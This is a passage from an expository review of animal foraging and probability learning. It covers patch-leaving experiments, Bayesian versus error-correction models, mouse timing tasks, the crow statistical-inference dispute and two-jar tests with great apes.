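Lima judged that the birds matched the model qualitatively but not quantitatively. The model predicted that birds would leave after a set number of holes for each environment, but they sometimes left earlier or later. Their most common number matched the prediction in two of the three environments. Lima suspected that woodpeckers count poorly and may partly rely on a sense of elapsed time.

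Green judged the birds more favourably after calculating how much food their variable behaviour would bring in. In the half-full environment, they would have obtained food at over 94% of the best possible rate. A bird that searched every log completely, regardless of what it found, would have managed about 56%. Green assumes that 60% of the logs were empty and Valone assumes 50%, but the best limit is three empty holes in either case.

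The two verdicts are compatible because the exact number of holes makes little difference to the bird's intake. With Valone's figures and a flight worth four holes, a bird that always left after four empty holes instead of three would lose only 0.2% of its intake. Three is still the best limit if 90% of the logs are empty, because a bird in such a poor environment has less to gain by moving on. The birds' behaviour is therefore good evidence that they had learned how full the better logs were, but very little evidence of what share of logs they expected to be empty.

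### Does a find mean more food or less?

A stronger test uses two environments in which finding a reward should have opposite effects on an animal's decision to leave. Biernaskie, Walker and Gegear did this with bumblebees in 2009, in an experiment that Valone describes. Each patch had 12 artificial flowers. In the uniform environment, five flowers in every patch held a reward. In the variable environment, half the patches had one reward and half had nine, so the average was also five.

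When an animal arrives at a patch, each flower has a 42% chance of holding a reward in either environment. If the first flower has one, the uniform environment has four rewards left among eleven flowers, so the chance for the next flower falls to 36%. In the variable environment, the patch is now 90% likely to be one of those with nine rewards, so the chance rises to 65%. If the second flower also has a reward, the chance falls to 30% in the uniform environment and rises to 70% in the variable one.

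The bees each visited at least 45 patches in two or three hours of training. Those in the uniform environment became more likely to leave after each reward. Those in the variable environment were least likely to leave after the second reward, when a bee can be certain that seven more remain. If the bees had judged a patch only by what they had found in it, they would have had no reason to respond so differently in the two environments.

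Valone's own earlier experiment with wild black-chinned hummingbirds gave less clear results. It also used patches of 12 artificial flowers, with an average of 3.5 rewards per patch. In a simple environment, each patch had either two or five rewards, and in a complex one, it had between zero and seven. Valone reasoned that as a bird found more rewards in a patch, it should tolerate more empty flowers before leaving if it used only the current sample, but fewer if it knew how many rewards a patch could hold.

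In the simple environment, six of the seven birds became less patient as they found more, and the trend was statistically significant in four. In the complex environment, two birds showed this trend significantly and three showed the opposite. The trends appeared after about 25 patches, when a bird in the complex environment had met each of the eight kinds only about three times. The mathematical analysis in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) suggests that so few visits would be a handicap, because a forager learns how common each kind of patch is only by visiting many patches, however long it spends in each.

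Valone's prediction of a steady decline in patience also doesn't exactly match Bayes' rule. In the simple environment, a third reward proves that two more remain, so a Bayesian bird should become more patient at that point, as the bees did after their second reward. A steady decline still fits the idea that the birds knew roughly how much a patch could hold.

### What foragers leave behind

Researchers often cannot watch every probe an animal makes, but they can count the food that remains when it leaves, which is called the giving-up density. They usually set two patches side by side that differ only in how much food they hold. Valone and Joel Brown showed in 1989 that researchers can use these counts to distinguish between four ways an animal might use information. The table gives an invented example in which animals search at random and a patch starts with either 100 seeds or 50.

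| Forager | Left of 100 seeds | Left of 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient: knows what each patch holds | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed-time: stays equally long in both | 40 | 20 |
| Sample-only: leaves when its average yield since arrival falls to a set level | 6 | 20 |
| Bayesian: also has a prior that patches hold about 75 seeds | 22 | 17 |

The omniscient forager follows Charnov's theorem and leaves both patches at the same seed density. The fixed-time forager takes 60% of the seeds from each patch. The sample-only forager stays too long in the rich patch because the many seeds it found early keep its average high after most of the seeds are gone.

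The Bayesian forager makes milder errors. It arrives at the poor patch expecting 75 seeds and lowers its estimate as it searches, but the estimate is still too high when it leaves, so it stays too long. In the rich patch its estimate is too low and it leaves too soon. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020) reports the same pattern. When patch quality is very uncertain, even an ideal forager overuses poor patches and underuses rich ones. An animal that departs from Charnov's theorem may therefore be making good use of limited information.

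Valone counts nine species in which the food left behind fits the Bayesian pattern. Four are birds: the red knot, the Inca dove, the common crane and the lesser spotted woodpecker. The other five are mammals: Merriam's kangaroo rat, the Arizona pocket mouse, the round-tailed ground squirrel, the chimpanzee and the degu, a South American rodent.

The degus changed their behaviour as they gained experience. Vásquez, Grossi and Márquez gave each of 24 wild-caught animals two trays of sand every day for 21 days, one with 12 grams of food and the other with 8, and always put the richer tray in the same place. On days 1 to 4 the degus searched both trays about equally, like fixed-time foragers. On days 5 to 16 they put more effort into the richer tray but still left more food in it, which is the Bayesian pattern. From day 17 they left equal amounts in both, as if they knew what each tray held.

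The middle stage has another possible explanation. The Bayesian pattern covers everything between the fixed-time and omniscient results, so an animal gradually learning which tray was better would pass through it. A group in which only some animals had learned this would also produce it on average. The same doubt applies to the other eight species wherever the animals could partly tell a rich patch from a poor one by sight or smell.

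### Simple rules for leaving

An animal that follows a much simpler rule may do nearly as well as a Bayesian. Since the 1950s biologists have proposed that animals leave a patch after a fixed time, after a fixed number of finds, or after a fixed wait without food. Each find restarts this wait, which biologists call the giving-up time. How well each rule works depends on how food is distributed.

Leaving after a fixed number of rewards works best where all patches hold the same number. In the bumblebees' uniform environment, a bee that always left after five rewards would never leave one behind or search an empty patch. The same rule would work badly in the variable environment, where half the patches hold only one reward and the bee would keep searching them after taking it.

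Spending a fixed time in each patch works where food is scattered completely at random. There, an animal can't use what it has found in one part of a patch to predict what is in the rest, so it has no reason to stay longer after finding food. Green cites a calculation that the best forager in such an environment takes the same proportion of food from every patch.

Where some patches are much richer than others, each find is evidence of a rich patch and a long gap is evidence of a poor one, so an animal benefits from restarting its wait after each find. Green showed in 1987 that leaving after a fixed time without a find is nearly the best policy for one common model of clumped food. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's simulations, counting finds worked best where patches were similar, but timing the gaps worked better once the patches' richness varied by more than about a quarter.

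One mechanism could produce both kinds of behaviour. In Davidson and El Hady's model, the animal keeps a running tally and leaves the patch when the tally reaches a threshold. With one setting, the tally climbs steadily over time and each find pushes it back, so finding food makes the animal stay longer. With another, time has no effect and each find moves the tally closer to the threshold, so the animal leaves after a fixed amount of food. An animal that could adjust these settings through experience might behave like the bumblebees without calculating a posterior probability.

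Woodpeckers did not follow any of the simple rules that Lima tested, including leaving after a fixed wait, but people often seem to use a rule of this kind. In Lin and von Helversen (2025), *Feedback based on simple strategies facilitates strategy execution and selection in foraging*, most participants in a patch-leaving game began with a rule based on the time since their last find. They performed better after feedback on when they should have left.

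### Mice on a track

*Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* (Webb, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) compared simple rules with Charnov's theorem and with Bayesian models. Eight mice ran back and forth between two ports that dispensed drops of sugar water. The drops became rarer the longer a mouse stayed, and the port refilled while the mouse was at the other end. From day to day, the researchers changed the track's length and how quickly the supply ran down. The mice stayed longer when the supply lasted longer and when the other port was farther away, as the theorem predicts.

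The theorem did less well at predicting how long each visit would last. Visits typically lasted about 8 seconds. When the drops came at fairly regular intervals, the theorem's predictions, using the true values for each day, were typically off by 4.9 seconds. That was no better than assuming that each mouse always stayed for its own average time. Assuming that mice left after a fixed number of drops gave a larger error of 6.6 seconds, and assuming that they left after a fixed wait since the last drop gave 5.9. The error fell to 4.1 seconds when Webb and colleagues assumed that the mice followed the theorem but misjudged the travel time and how fast the supply ran down.

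On other days the drops came much more irregularly, so a mouse could easily mistake luck for a rich port. A Bayesian model that combined a prior with the timing of drops on the current visit predicted best, with an error of 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.0 for the theorem with mistaken values and 4.7 for the fixed wait. The mice stayed longer when a lucky run made the supply look better than it was, and left sooner after an unlucky run.

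However, the comparison gives the more complex models an advantage. Webb and colleagues fitted those models' values separately to each kind of environment, but assumed that each mouse's fixed wait was the same everywhere. They did not test another simple rule, in which a mouse waits longer on days with a longer track.

### Staying too long

The mice tended to stay longer than the theorem predicts, especially when the supply ran down quickly. Many other animals do the same. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that simulated agents trained with rewards to collect apples came close to the theorem's predictions but also left too late.

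Uncertainty about patch quality only partly explains why animals stay too long, because it should make them leave rich patches too early. Danger may be another reason, since an animal that is more exposed to predators while travelling than while feeding should travel less often. Davidson and El Hady also show that animals should stay longer if extra food is worth less to them when food is plentiful.

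Timing errors may matter too, because leaving too early reduces intake more than leaving too late. In the berry example with a five-minute journey, a bird that stays 50% longer than the best time loses 5% of its intake, while one that leaves after half the best time loses 13%. A bird that cannot time its departure exactly would therefore do better to aim a little late.

Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from two groups of people (39 and 29) and from eight rats. The people collected virtual milk or berries, and the rats pressed a lever for sugar water that shrank in volume with each press. Charnov's theorem predicts that the same forager in the same situation will always leave at the same moment, but both the people and the rats varied a great deal in when they left.

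Scholey and colleagues could account for this variation with a model in which the forager knows its current reward exactly but chooses partly at random. As the reward shrinks, the forager becomes more likely to leave, but there is no set point at which it is certain to. Such randomness might also explain why Lima's woodpeckers did not always search the same number of holes. It cannot fully explain the mice's behavior, because their departures varied partly with the luck of each visit.

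### Does a Bayesian fit show Bayesian computation?

The main objection to this research is that an animal's behaviour can fit a Bayesian model even if the animal does no Bayesian computation, as with the squirrel that learns only how much longer a nut is likely to take. The calculations for Lima's logs also show that the best policy may depend little on the prior.

Valone accepts much of this. His review gathers evidence that animals might make Bayesian-like estimates, but he says it is not a critical test of how they decide. He notes that the bumblebee and hummingbird experiments did not test other ways of using information, so they cannot rule out other explanations. The method of paired patches also assumes that animals can keep track of a patch's quality while they feed. He recommends testing Bayesian models against alternatives such as error-correction rules, in which an animal shifts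 its expectation part of the way towards each new result.

A bee with one fixed rule for all environments could not have responded to a second reward by leaving in one environment and staying in the other, and a woodpecker with no memory of earlier logs could not have adjusted its search to how full those logs had been. These animals had therefore learned something about the distribution of food, but the experiments do not show in what form they stored it.

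One of Valone's examples shows how simple that form could be. Higginson and colleagues modelled a small bird in winter that has to avoid both starvation and predators, while food alternates between scarce and plentiful periods. Unless conditions change quickly, a bird that uses only its fat reserves to decide how hard to forage survives almost as often as one that estimates the state of the environment by Bayes' rule. This is because its reserves already reflect how much food it has found lately.

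## Do animals estimate a probability, or only strengthen and weaken habits?

An animal's memory could work much like the fat reserves of the small bird in Higginson's model. It could hold a single value for each place, cue or action that rises after a reward and falls after a failure. This value can come very close to the true chance of a reward, so accurate behaviour alone does not show that an animal has estimated a probability.

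### The error-correction rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind in 1972. An animal has an expectation, *v*, that a cue will bring a reward. After each trial the expectation moves part of the way towards what actually happened:

*v* becomes *v* + *e*(*r* − *v*).

Here *r* is 1 if the reward came and 0 if it did not, and *e* is the learning rate, a fraction between 0 and 1. *Apparent statistical inference in crows may reflect simple reinforcement learning* (George, Dwyer and colleagues, 2024) traces such rules back more than seventy years and cites recordings of brain activity in humans and animals that support them.

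The table shows two animals that start with *v* at 0.5 and press a lever ten times. Seven of the presses produce a reward.

| Press | Reward? | *v* if *e* = 0.1 | *v* if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | no | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 4 | yes | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 5 | yes | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 6 | yes | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 8 | yes | 0.64 | 0.73 |
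| 9 | no | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 10 | yes | 0.61 | 0.68 |

If the true chance of a reward is *p*, then *v* changes on average by *e*(*p* − *v*) per trial. It tends to rise when it is below *p* and fall when it is above, so it settles around *p*. A lower learning rate keeps it closer to *p*. If the lever continues to give a reward 70% of the time, *v* will have a standard deviation of about 0.1 around 0.7 for the slow learner and 0.26 for the fast one.

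The fast learner has the advantage when the odds change. If the chance of a reward drops from 0.7 to 0.2, its *v* will on average move 90% of the way to the new value in 4 trials, while the slow learner needs 22. Lo and Zhang's simulated animals faced the same trade-off in a drifting climate.

An animal that follows this rule can have the right number without representing it as a probability. Its *v* is an average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. If the lever paid two pellets 35% of the time, *v* would settle around 0.7, just as it does for one pellet 70% of the time. An animal with only *v* could not tell these levers apart. It also has no record of how many trials the value is based on. A *v* of 0.5 will change by the same amount at the next reward whether it follows two trials or two thousand, whereas a Bayesian who believed the odds were stable would hardly change an estimate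 based on two thousand.

The rule does not always produce the right number either. If an animal learns twice as fast from rewards as from failures, its *v* will settle at about 0.33 when the true chance is 0.2, 0.67 when it is 0.5, and 0.89 when it is 0.8. All three values are too high, but they are in the right order.

*Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task* fitted several such rules to the choices of mice with two levers. The best-fitting rule had separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, although a simpler rule with one rate recovered the true average rewards. Every mouse that could reliably press both levers learned to prefer one that gave a reward 80% of the time to one that did so 20% of the time, taking 14 daily sessions on average. Some mice also learned to tell 70% from 30%, but only a few could tell 60% from 40%. These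 mice could rank the levers when the chances were far apart, but the experiment was not designed to show more than ranking.

### When should a mouse stop waiting?

Balci, Freestone and Gallistel (2009), in *Risk assessment in man and mouse*, tested mice and people on a task that can reveal more than a ranking of options. Dambrot (2012), in *Of mice and mental models*, describes a later version for mice with waits of 3 and 9 seconds. A mouse starts a trial by poking its nose into a hopper, and lights then come on in two feeding hoppers. One feeding hopper is for short trials and gives a pellet if the mouse is poking there when 3 seconds are up. The other is for long trials and gives a pellet for the first poke after 9 seconds. The mouse gets no signal showing which kind of trial it is in.

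The mouse should therefore begin at the short hopper and move to the long one if no pellet comes. A mouse with perfect timing would leave just after 3 seconds and never lose a pellet. But animals' timing errors grow in proportion to the time they are judging. A mouse that aims to leave soon after 3 seconds will often leave too early and lose the pellet on short trials, while one that aims for close to 9 seconds will sometimes stay too long and lose it on long trials. The mouse should aim to switch later when short trials are more common.

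Balcı, Freestone and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal temporal risk assessment*, give a formula for the average gain. Let *p* be the chance of a short trial, *t* the time at which the mouse aims to switch, and *ω* its timing error as a fraction of *t*. For mice, which received equal rewards and no penalties, the formula reduces to

average gain = *p*[1 − Φ((3 − *t*)/*ωt*)] + (1 − *p*)Φ((9 − *t*)/*ωt*),

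where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the chance that the trial is short and the mouse is still at the short hopper. The second is the chance that the trial is long and the mouse has moved in time. For people, the researchers also varied the rewards and penalties, so their formula gives each of the four outcomes its own payoff.

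The mice earned 99%, and the people 98%, of the most they could have earned given their timing errors. These high percentages are not strong evidence that both species knew the odds.

### The flat-payoff problem

The next table applies the formula to the 3-second and 9-second version, with a timing error of 20%. It compares a mouse that always aims for the best time with one that aims for 5.76 seconds whatever the odds.

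| Chance of a short trial | Best switch time (seconds) | Pellets per 1,000 trials at the best time | Pellets per 1,000 trials at 5.76 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.37 | 998.3 | 997.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.76 | 994.6 | 994.6 |
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 993.8 | 993.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.29 | 994.4 | 992.3 |

When the chance of a short trial rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a mouse that ignores the change still earns 99.8% of the maximum. It doesn't need to aim for exactly 5.76 seconds, because any fixed target between 5.2 and 6.4 seconds would earn at least 99% under both sets of odds. A mouse could therefore earn 99% by starting at the short hopper and leaving somewhere in the middle. The payoff changes little near the best policy, which is also why Lima's woodpeckers lost almost nothing by searching one hole too many.

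Balcı and colleagues also trained rats on a task in which poor timing loses more food. The rats had to wait a minimum time between presses of a lever, and a press that came too soon earned nothing and restarted the clock. If a rat has a timing error of 20% and its errors are normally distributed, it would earn the most by aiming about 28% beyond the minimum. Aiming exactly at the minimum would earn it only 74% as much food. The median rat earned 98% of the maximum when the minimum was 7 seconds and 96% when it was 14. These percentages are better evidence of adjustment, but the probability involved is the rat's own chance of pressing too early, and the rats had 42 sessions to find a good waiting time by trial and error.

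For the switch task, Balcı and colleagues report the slope of a line relating each subject's actual switch time to its best one. A subject that ignored the odds and had a constant timing error would have a slope of 0, and one that shifted its switch time by exactly the right amount would have a slope of 1. The average slope was 1.05 for mice and 0.81 for people. Both differed significantly from 0, and neither differed significantly from 1.

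This is much stronger evidence than the percentages, and stronger than individual switch times. Switching at 5.76 seconds implies a probability of 0.5, and switching at 6.00 seconds implies 0.75. If a mouse's sense of time ran just 4% slow, an experimenter could mistake an estimate of 0.5 for one of 0.75. A slope is less sensitive to such an error because the error affects the switch times before and after the change in much the same way.

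The switch task therefore comes close to showing that animals estimate the right probability, but mainly for changes in probability. A slope can fail to differ significantly from 1 because it is close to 1 or because the data are too scattered to tell. Differences in timing precision also cause some of the variation in best switch times. With a timing error of 30% instead of 20%, the best time at even odds falls from 5.76 to 5.50 seconds, so part of the slope may reflect how well animals allow for their own timing errors.

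Later experiments found less regular adjustment. In *Probabilistic Information Modulates the Timed Response Inhibition Deficit in Aging Mice*, mice given short trials 75% of the time switched at 5.60 seconds on average, compared with 4.85 seconds for mice given them 25% of the time. Nearly all of this difference came from the old mice. The reported averages imply that the young mice in the two groups differed by only about 0.1 seconds. In *The after-hours circadian mutant has reduced phenotypic plasticity in behaviors at multiple timescales*, six mice with a mutation in a gene for the daily clock failed to adjust their switch times when the odds changed.

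### Do mice adjust too fast for reinforcement?

If a change in the odds makes so little difference to what a mouse earns, it is hard to see how rewards could teach the mouse to adjust. Randy Gallistel and Aaron Kheifets built an argument on this. A mouse might reach a good switch time in two ways. Its switch times might vary, with the successful ones becoming more common and the others rarer, or it might notice that the odds have changed and work out a new time. Gallistel told Dambrot that both processes end in nearly the best behaviour, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at how the behaviour changes along the way.

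The original experiment offered a hint, because the subjects reached a good switch time so quickly that Balci and colleagues found no discernible improvement over trials. In *Mice take calculated risks*, Kheifets and Gallistel (2012) then changed the odds, and the mice adjusted their switch times more quickly and abruptly than the researchers thought reinforcement could explain. Kheifets and Gallistel concluded that mice represent probabilities and calculate with them, even when the benefit is negligible. In a follow-up, *Adapting without reinforcement* (2012), they added that the mice changed their behaviour after missing too few rewards for those misses to have caused the change.

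The table shows how little reinforcement a mouse has to learn from. After the chance of a short trial rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a mouse that keeps aiming for 5.76 seconds loses one extra pellet in about 460 trials. It would need thousands of trials to learn from its pellets alone that 6.29 seconds is better. The flat payoff makes the 99% score weak evidence, but it also makes a quick adjustment stronger evidence that the mouse is estimating a probability.

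This is a strong argument against the idea that rewards strengthen or weaken particular switch times, but a weaker one against error correction in general. When a trial ends, the mouse can tell whether the trial was short or long, even if it got no pellet. It could use the rule to keep a running *v* for "short trial", with *r* equal to 1 after a short trial and 0 after a long one. This *v* would respond to a change in the odds long before the mouse had lost many pellets. The mouse would still need a way to turn *v* into a switch time, so it would have more than a set of habits, but its estimate of the odds could come from a very simple rule.

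The mice's switch times changed abruptly, which is also hard to explain with such a rule. A low learning rate would make them drift gradually to their new level, while a high one would make them jump not only then but after every chance run of short or long trials, which they did not do. With *e* at 0.5 and even odds, a mouse using the best switch time for its current *v* would switch about 0.45 seconds later after a short trial than after a long one, and a few hundred trials would be enough to detect this. With *e* at 0.1, the difference would be only 0.08 seconds, which is easy to miss when switch times have a standard deviation of more than a second. The argument is therefore stronger against very fast learning than against moderately fast learning, such as *e* at 0.1, where *v* covers 90% of a change in 22 trials.

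The learning rate also doesn't have to be fixed. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) compared models of how mice learn when the better option changes between blocks of trials. A standard reinforcement rule with four parameters adapted more slowly than the mice. A model that combined Bayesian inference with reinforcement adapted as fast as the mice, but so did a more elaborate reinforcement rule. The paper also tested a Pearce–Hall rule, in which surprising results raise the learning rate. With such a rule, a mouse's *v* could stay steady while the odds were stable and change quickly after they shifted. The task differed from Kheifets and Gallistel's, so this doesn't answer them directly, but it weakens the inference that an animal that adjusts quickly is calculating with probabilities.

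In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (2025), mice listened to a sequence of tones and silences and could lick a spout for water once conditions were safe. They waited longer when the sounds were a less reliable guide. When the reliability changed, they adjusted their waiting time within the first trial, before they had any feedback, so they must have used the sounds themselves. But they had been trained extensively, so they may have been recalling a waiting time that suited a familiar pattern of sounds.

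Mice may also use both methods. Le (2023) studied mice that had to change direction whenever the rewarded side changed, and found that most individual mice mixed strategies. Some of their transitions fitted simple reinforcement, and others fitted inference about which side was currently rewarded. The mice also often went back to a direction that was no longer rewarded. Averaging many such transitions could hide that a mouse switches between habit and estimation.

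### What is half a chance worth to a rat?

Breton, Conover and Shizgal (2014), in *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking*, came closer to measuring a subjective probability directly. Ten rats held down a lever to earn bursts of electrical stimulation in a part of the brain where it is rewarding. Each burst required holding the lever for a set total time. Meeting this requirement always earned the stimulation on some trials, and earned it with a probability of 0.75 or 0.5 on others.

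When a rat has to work longer for each chance at a reward, it spends less of its time on the lever and more on grooming, resting and exploring. In the researchers' model, the value of working is the strength of the reward times its subjective probability, divided by the required work time (effort also matters, but it stayed the same). Suppose a rat spends half its time working for a guaranteed reward when the required time is 20 seconds. If it judges probabilities correctly, it should still spend half its time working when the probability is 0.75 and the required time is 15 seconds, or when the probability is 0.5 and the required time is 10 seconds. If a probability of 0.5 feels like 0.4 to the rat, the required time will have to fall to 8 seconds for the rat to work that much.

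A rat might also work less because the stimulation feels weaker, so the researchers varied the strength of the stimulation as well as the work required to get it. Lowering the probability consistently changed how much work the rats would do, but had only small and inconsistent effects on how strong the stimulation had to be to produce a given level of reward. Over the range they tested, the researchers could not distinguish the rats' subjective probabilities from the true ones.

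This is good evidence that the rats used the right probability, since the researchers varied the payoff in steps at more than one true probability and the rats' turning point moved with the probability. However, apart from the certain reward used for comparison, the researchers tested only probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether rats overweight small chances, as the monkeys tested by Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues did. The researchers also lowered the prices they offered by about 25% when the probability was 0.75 and by about 50% when it was 0.5, so a rat that judged each price against the others in its condition would have produced the same result. This seems less likely because risky and certain trials came in random order.

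Even a perfect result would not show how the rats did it. A reward that takes 10 seconds of work and arrives half the time gives the same return per second as a certain reward that takes 20 seconds. A rat that kept a running average of reward per second would get the right number in this task without tracking the probability and the work time separately.

### The crow dispute

Researchers have disagreed more openly about birds. The disagreement began with an experiment on pigeons by Roberts, MacDonald and Lo (2018), described by George and colleagues. Ten pecks at one coloured light produced a reward 75% of the time, and ten pecks at another produced one 25% of the time. When both lights came on together, the pigeons at first chose the better one about 70% of the time, and after ten sessions about 95% of the time.

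The pigeons might have preferred the light that had brought them more food in total. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they showed the 25% light more often, so that both lights led to the same number of rewards. The pigeons still preferred the 75% light, though slightly less strongly. The researchers proposed that pigeons keep approximate counts of rewards and failures and compare the ratios. However, because the experiment used only two lights, it shows only that pigeons can correctly rank two very different chances.

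Johnston, Brecht and Nieder (2023), in *Crows flexibly apply statistical inferences based on previous experience*, gave two carrion crows a harder task. They showed the crows nine signs on a screen, one at a time. Each sign had its own probability of bringing a reward when pecked, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, and each crow had more than 5,200 training trials. They then offered the signs in pairs. Both crows chose the sign more likely to bring a reward at least 76% of the time in every session, including one held a month after the others.

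The crows did well from the start. Each of the 36 pairs appeared in two arrangements, and the first time they saw these 72 displays, the two crows chose correctly 51 and 52 times. Johnston and colleagues argued that "low-level associative learning strategies" could not explain this. They thought the crows had stored a probability for each sign and compared the probabilities as magnitudes, much as animals compare lengths or quantities. They called this true statistical inference, because a sign rewarded 60% of the time should be chosen over one rewarded 20% of the time but not over one rewarded 90% of the time.

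George and colleagues replied that the error-correction rule predicts all of this. The first presentations show that the crows did not learn about the pairs during the test, but they had already learned about each sign in training. A crow with a *v* for every sign only has to favour the higher one, and the 60% sign will then win or lose depending on what it appears with. To turn the values into choices, George and colleagues used a common formula:

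chance of choosing the left sign = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*v*<sub>left</sub> − *v*<sub>right</sub>))).

The number *β* sets how consistently the bird picks the higher value. When *β* is 6, the bird picks the higher value 65% of the time if the values differ by 0.1, and 92% of the time if they differ by 0.4. George and colleagues applied the rule to each crow's actual sequence of training trials, with learning rates of 0.003 and 0.005. The predictions accounted for 72% of the variation in one crow's choices between pairs and 80% in the other's.

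The two accounts make different predictions about pairs of probabilities that are the same distance apart. If crows compare probabilities as magnitudes, the ratio should matter, so 10% against 20% should be easier than 80% against 90%. In the formula, only the difference matters. Johnston and colleagues reported that choices got worse as the ratio of the lower to the higher probability approached 1. But pairs with a ratio close to 1 also tend to be close together. For example, 10% and 90% have a ratio of 0.11 and are 80 points apart, while 80% and 90% have a ratio of 0.89 and are 10 points apart. When George and colleagues compared only pairs with the same difference, they found no sign that a higher ratio made the choice harder, and in some comparisons it made the choice easier.

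Johnston and colleagues' own example counts against their account. One crow chose correctly 89% of the time between the 50% and 60% signs, but only 20% of the time between the 10% and 20% signs, where the larger ratio should have made the choice easier. The error-correction rule does not explain this either, since it predicts a preference of about 64% for both pairs. That crow seems to have liked the 10% sign or disliked the 20% sign for some reason that neither theory covers.

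George and colleagues make the stronger argument about ratios, but their model explains the control experiment less well. Johnston and colleagues trained the same crows on two new signs that were followed by a reward 80% and 40% of the time, and showed the 40% sign about twice as often so that both brought the same number of rewards. Both crows preferred the 80% sign. George and colleagues say that their simulated crows did too, but with a learning rate of 0.003 the preference would be small. The first crow's value for the 80% sign would have risen only to about 0.31 in 155 trials, and its value for the 40% sign to 0.26 in 335 trials. The formula then gives a preference of just 58%, compared with about 90% for the 80% and 40% signs in the main experiment.

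Johnston and colleagues report that the crows did about equally well on the two pairs. The significance level they give for the first crow implies a preference much stronger than 58%. A 58% preference would have needed more than 4,000 choices to reach that level, and the test lasted one session. The error-correction rule could still fit these results with a different learning rate. At 0.01, the highest rate that George and colleagues tried in their wider simulations, the predicted preference is about 83%. Crows that had already learned nine signs may well have learned two more at a faster rate, but the rates that fit the main experiment do not fit the control.

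The experiments show that crows can rank the signs in the right order, apart from some close pairs, but only two birds were tested. They cannot show whether the crows learned the probabilities themselves, because the crows never had to weigh a chance of reward against a drawback or a reward of a different size. In the simulations, after about 580 presentations of each sign, the crow with the slower learning rate would have a *v* of about 0.74 for the sign that was rewarded 90% of the time. Halving every *v* and doubling *β* would leave all its choices unchanged, so no number of such choices could reveal whether a crow's value for that sign was 0.9, 0.74 or 0.37.

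George and colleagues accept that one could call error correction a form of statistical inference. But then, they point out, biologists have long known that animals are capable of statistical inference, since sea slugs, snails and bees also learn from rewards.

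## Can animals judge odds they have seen but not learned by trial and error?

An animal that follows the error-correction rule cannot judge a new gamble until it has tried it a few times. But a person who sees one jar of mostly red sweets and another of mostly green ones knows at once which jar gives the better chance of a red one. Researchers have used transparent containers of food to test whether other animals can do the same.

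### The two-jar test

In *Apes are intuitive statisticians*, Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues (2014) adapted a test for human infants to chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. A researcher showed an ape two transparent buckets holding different mixtures of banana pellets, which the apes preferred, and carrot pieces. She took one item from each bucket, hid each in a separate fist and held out both fists. The ape got the item in the fist it touched. In half of the trials she crossed her arms first, so an ape that reached towards the better bucket would get the item from the other one.

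In the simplest version, one bucket holds 64 pellets and 16 carrots, and the other holds 16 pellets and 64 carrots. The chance of drawing a pellet is 80% from the first and 20% from the second. But an ape could choose correctly without comparing proportions, by picking the bucket with more pellets or the one with fewer carrots. Other mixtures make it possible to tell these strategies apart. The table gives the number of liked items first and disliked items second.

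| Better jar | Other jar | Chances of a liked item | Which jar has more liked items? | Which has fewer disliked items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64:16 | 16:64 | 80% and 20% | the better one | the better one |
| 12:3 | 100:400 | 80% and 20% | the other one | the better one |
| 100:200 | 22:200 | 33% and 10% | the better one | neither |

An animal could follow a simple rule, choosing either the jar with more liked items or the jar with fewer disliked ones, and no single pair of jars can rule out both rules. If the jar with the higher proportion of liked items doesn't have more of them, it must have fewer disliked ones. Researchers therefore need at least two tests, and an animal that switched between the rules could still pass them all.

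### Great apes

The apes chose the better bucket 71% of the time in the simplest test and 63% of the time when it held 12 pellets and 3 carrots and the other held 100 pellets and 400 carrots. The researcher always drew the more common item, so choosing the better bucket gave them a pellet every time in both tests. Because the apes could have learned from these results, their first choices are important evidence. On the first trial, 20 of 28 apes chose correctly in the simplest test and 20 of 26 did so in the 12:3 test, both statistically significant results. However, most apes took part in several of these tests, so a first trial was not always an ape's first experience of the procedure.

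In the 12:3 test, Rakoczy and colleagues also prevented the researcher from giving the answer away. An assistant had put the items in small tubes attached to the researcher's palms, and the researcher reached into a hidden compartment behind each bucket, so she didn't know the mixtures or what she was holding. When the buckets were opaque and the apes could only have used smell, they chose correctly exactly half the time.

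The better bucket had fewer carrots in all six tests that the apes could solve by looking, so they could have chosen it just by avoiding carrots. Rakoczy and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the results. Animals find it easier to compare two quantities when the ratio between them is larger, so apes that were avoiding carrots should have done much better with 3 carrots against 400 than with 16 against 64. The apes did about equally well in both tests. They did best, at 84%, with 64 carrots against 80, though in that test the worse bucket had no pellets.

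Eckert, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive statistical inferences in chimpanzees and humans follow Weber's law*, tested the carrot rule directly with 24 sanctuary chimpanzees in Uganda that had never done this kind of task. In the carrot test, the better bucket held four times as many carrots as the other, and the chimpanzees chose it 82% of the time. The better bucket also held far more peanuts, the preferred food in this study, so a chimpanzee could have passed by picking the bucket with more peanuts. Picking that way would have failed in the main tests, where the worse bucket always held twice as many peanuts as the better one.

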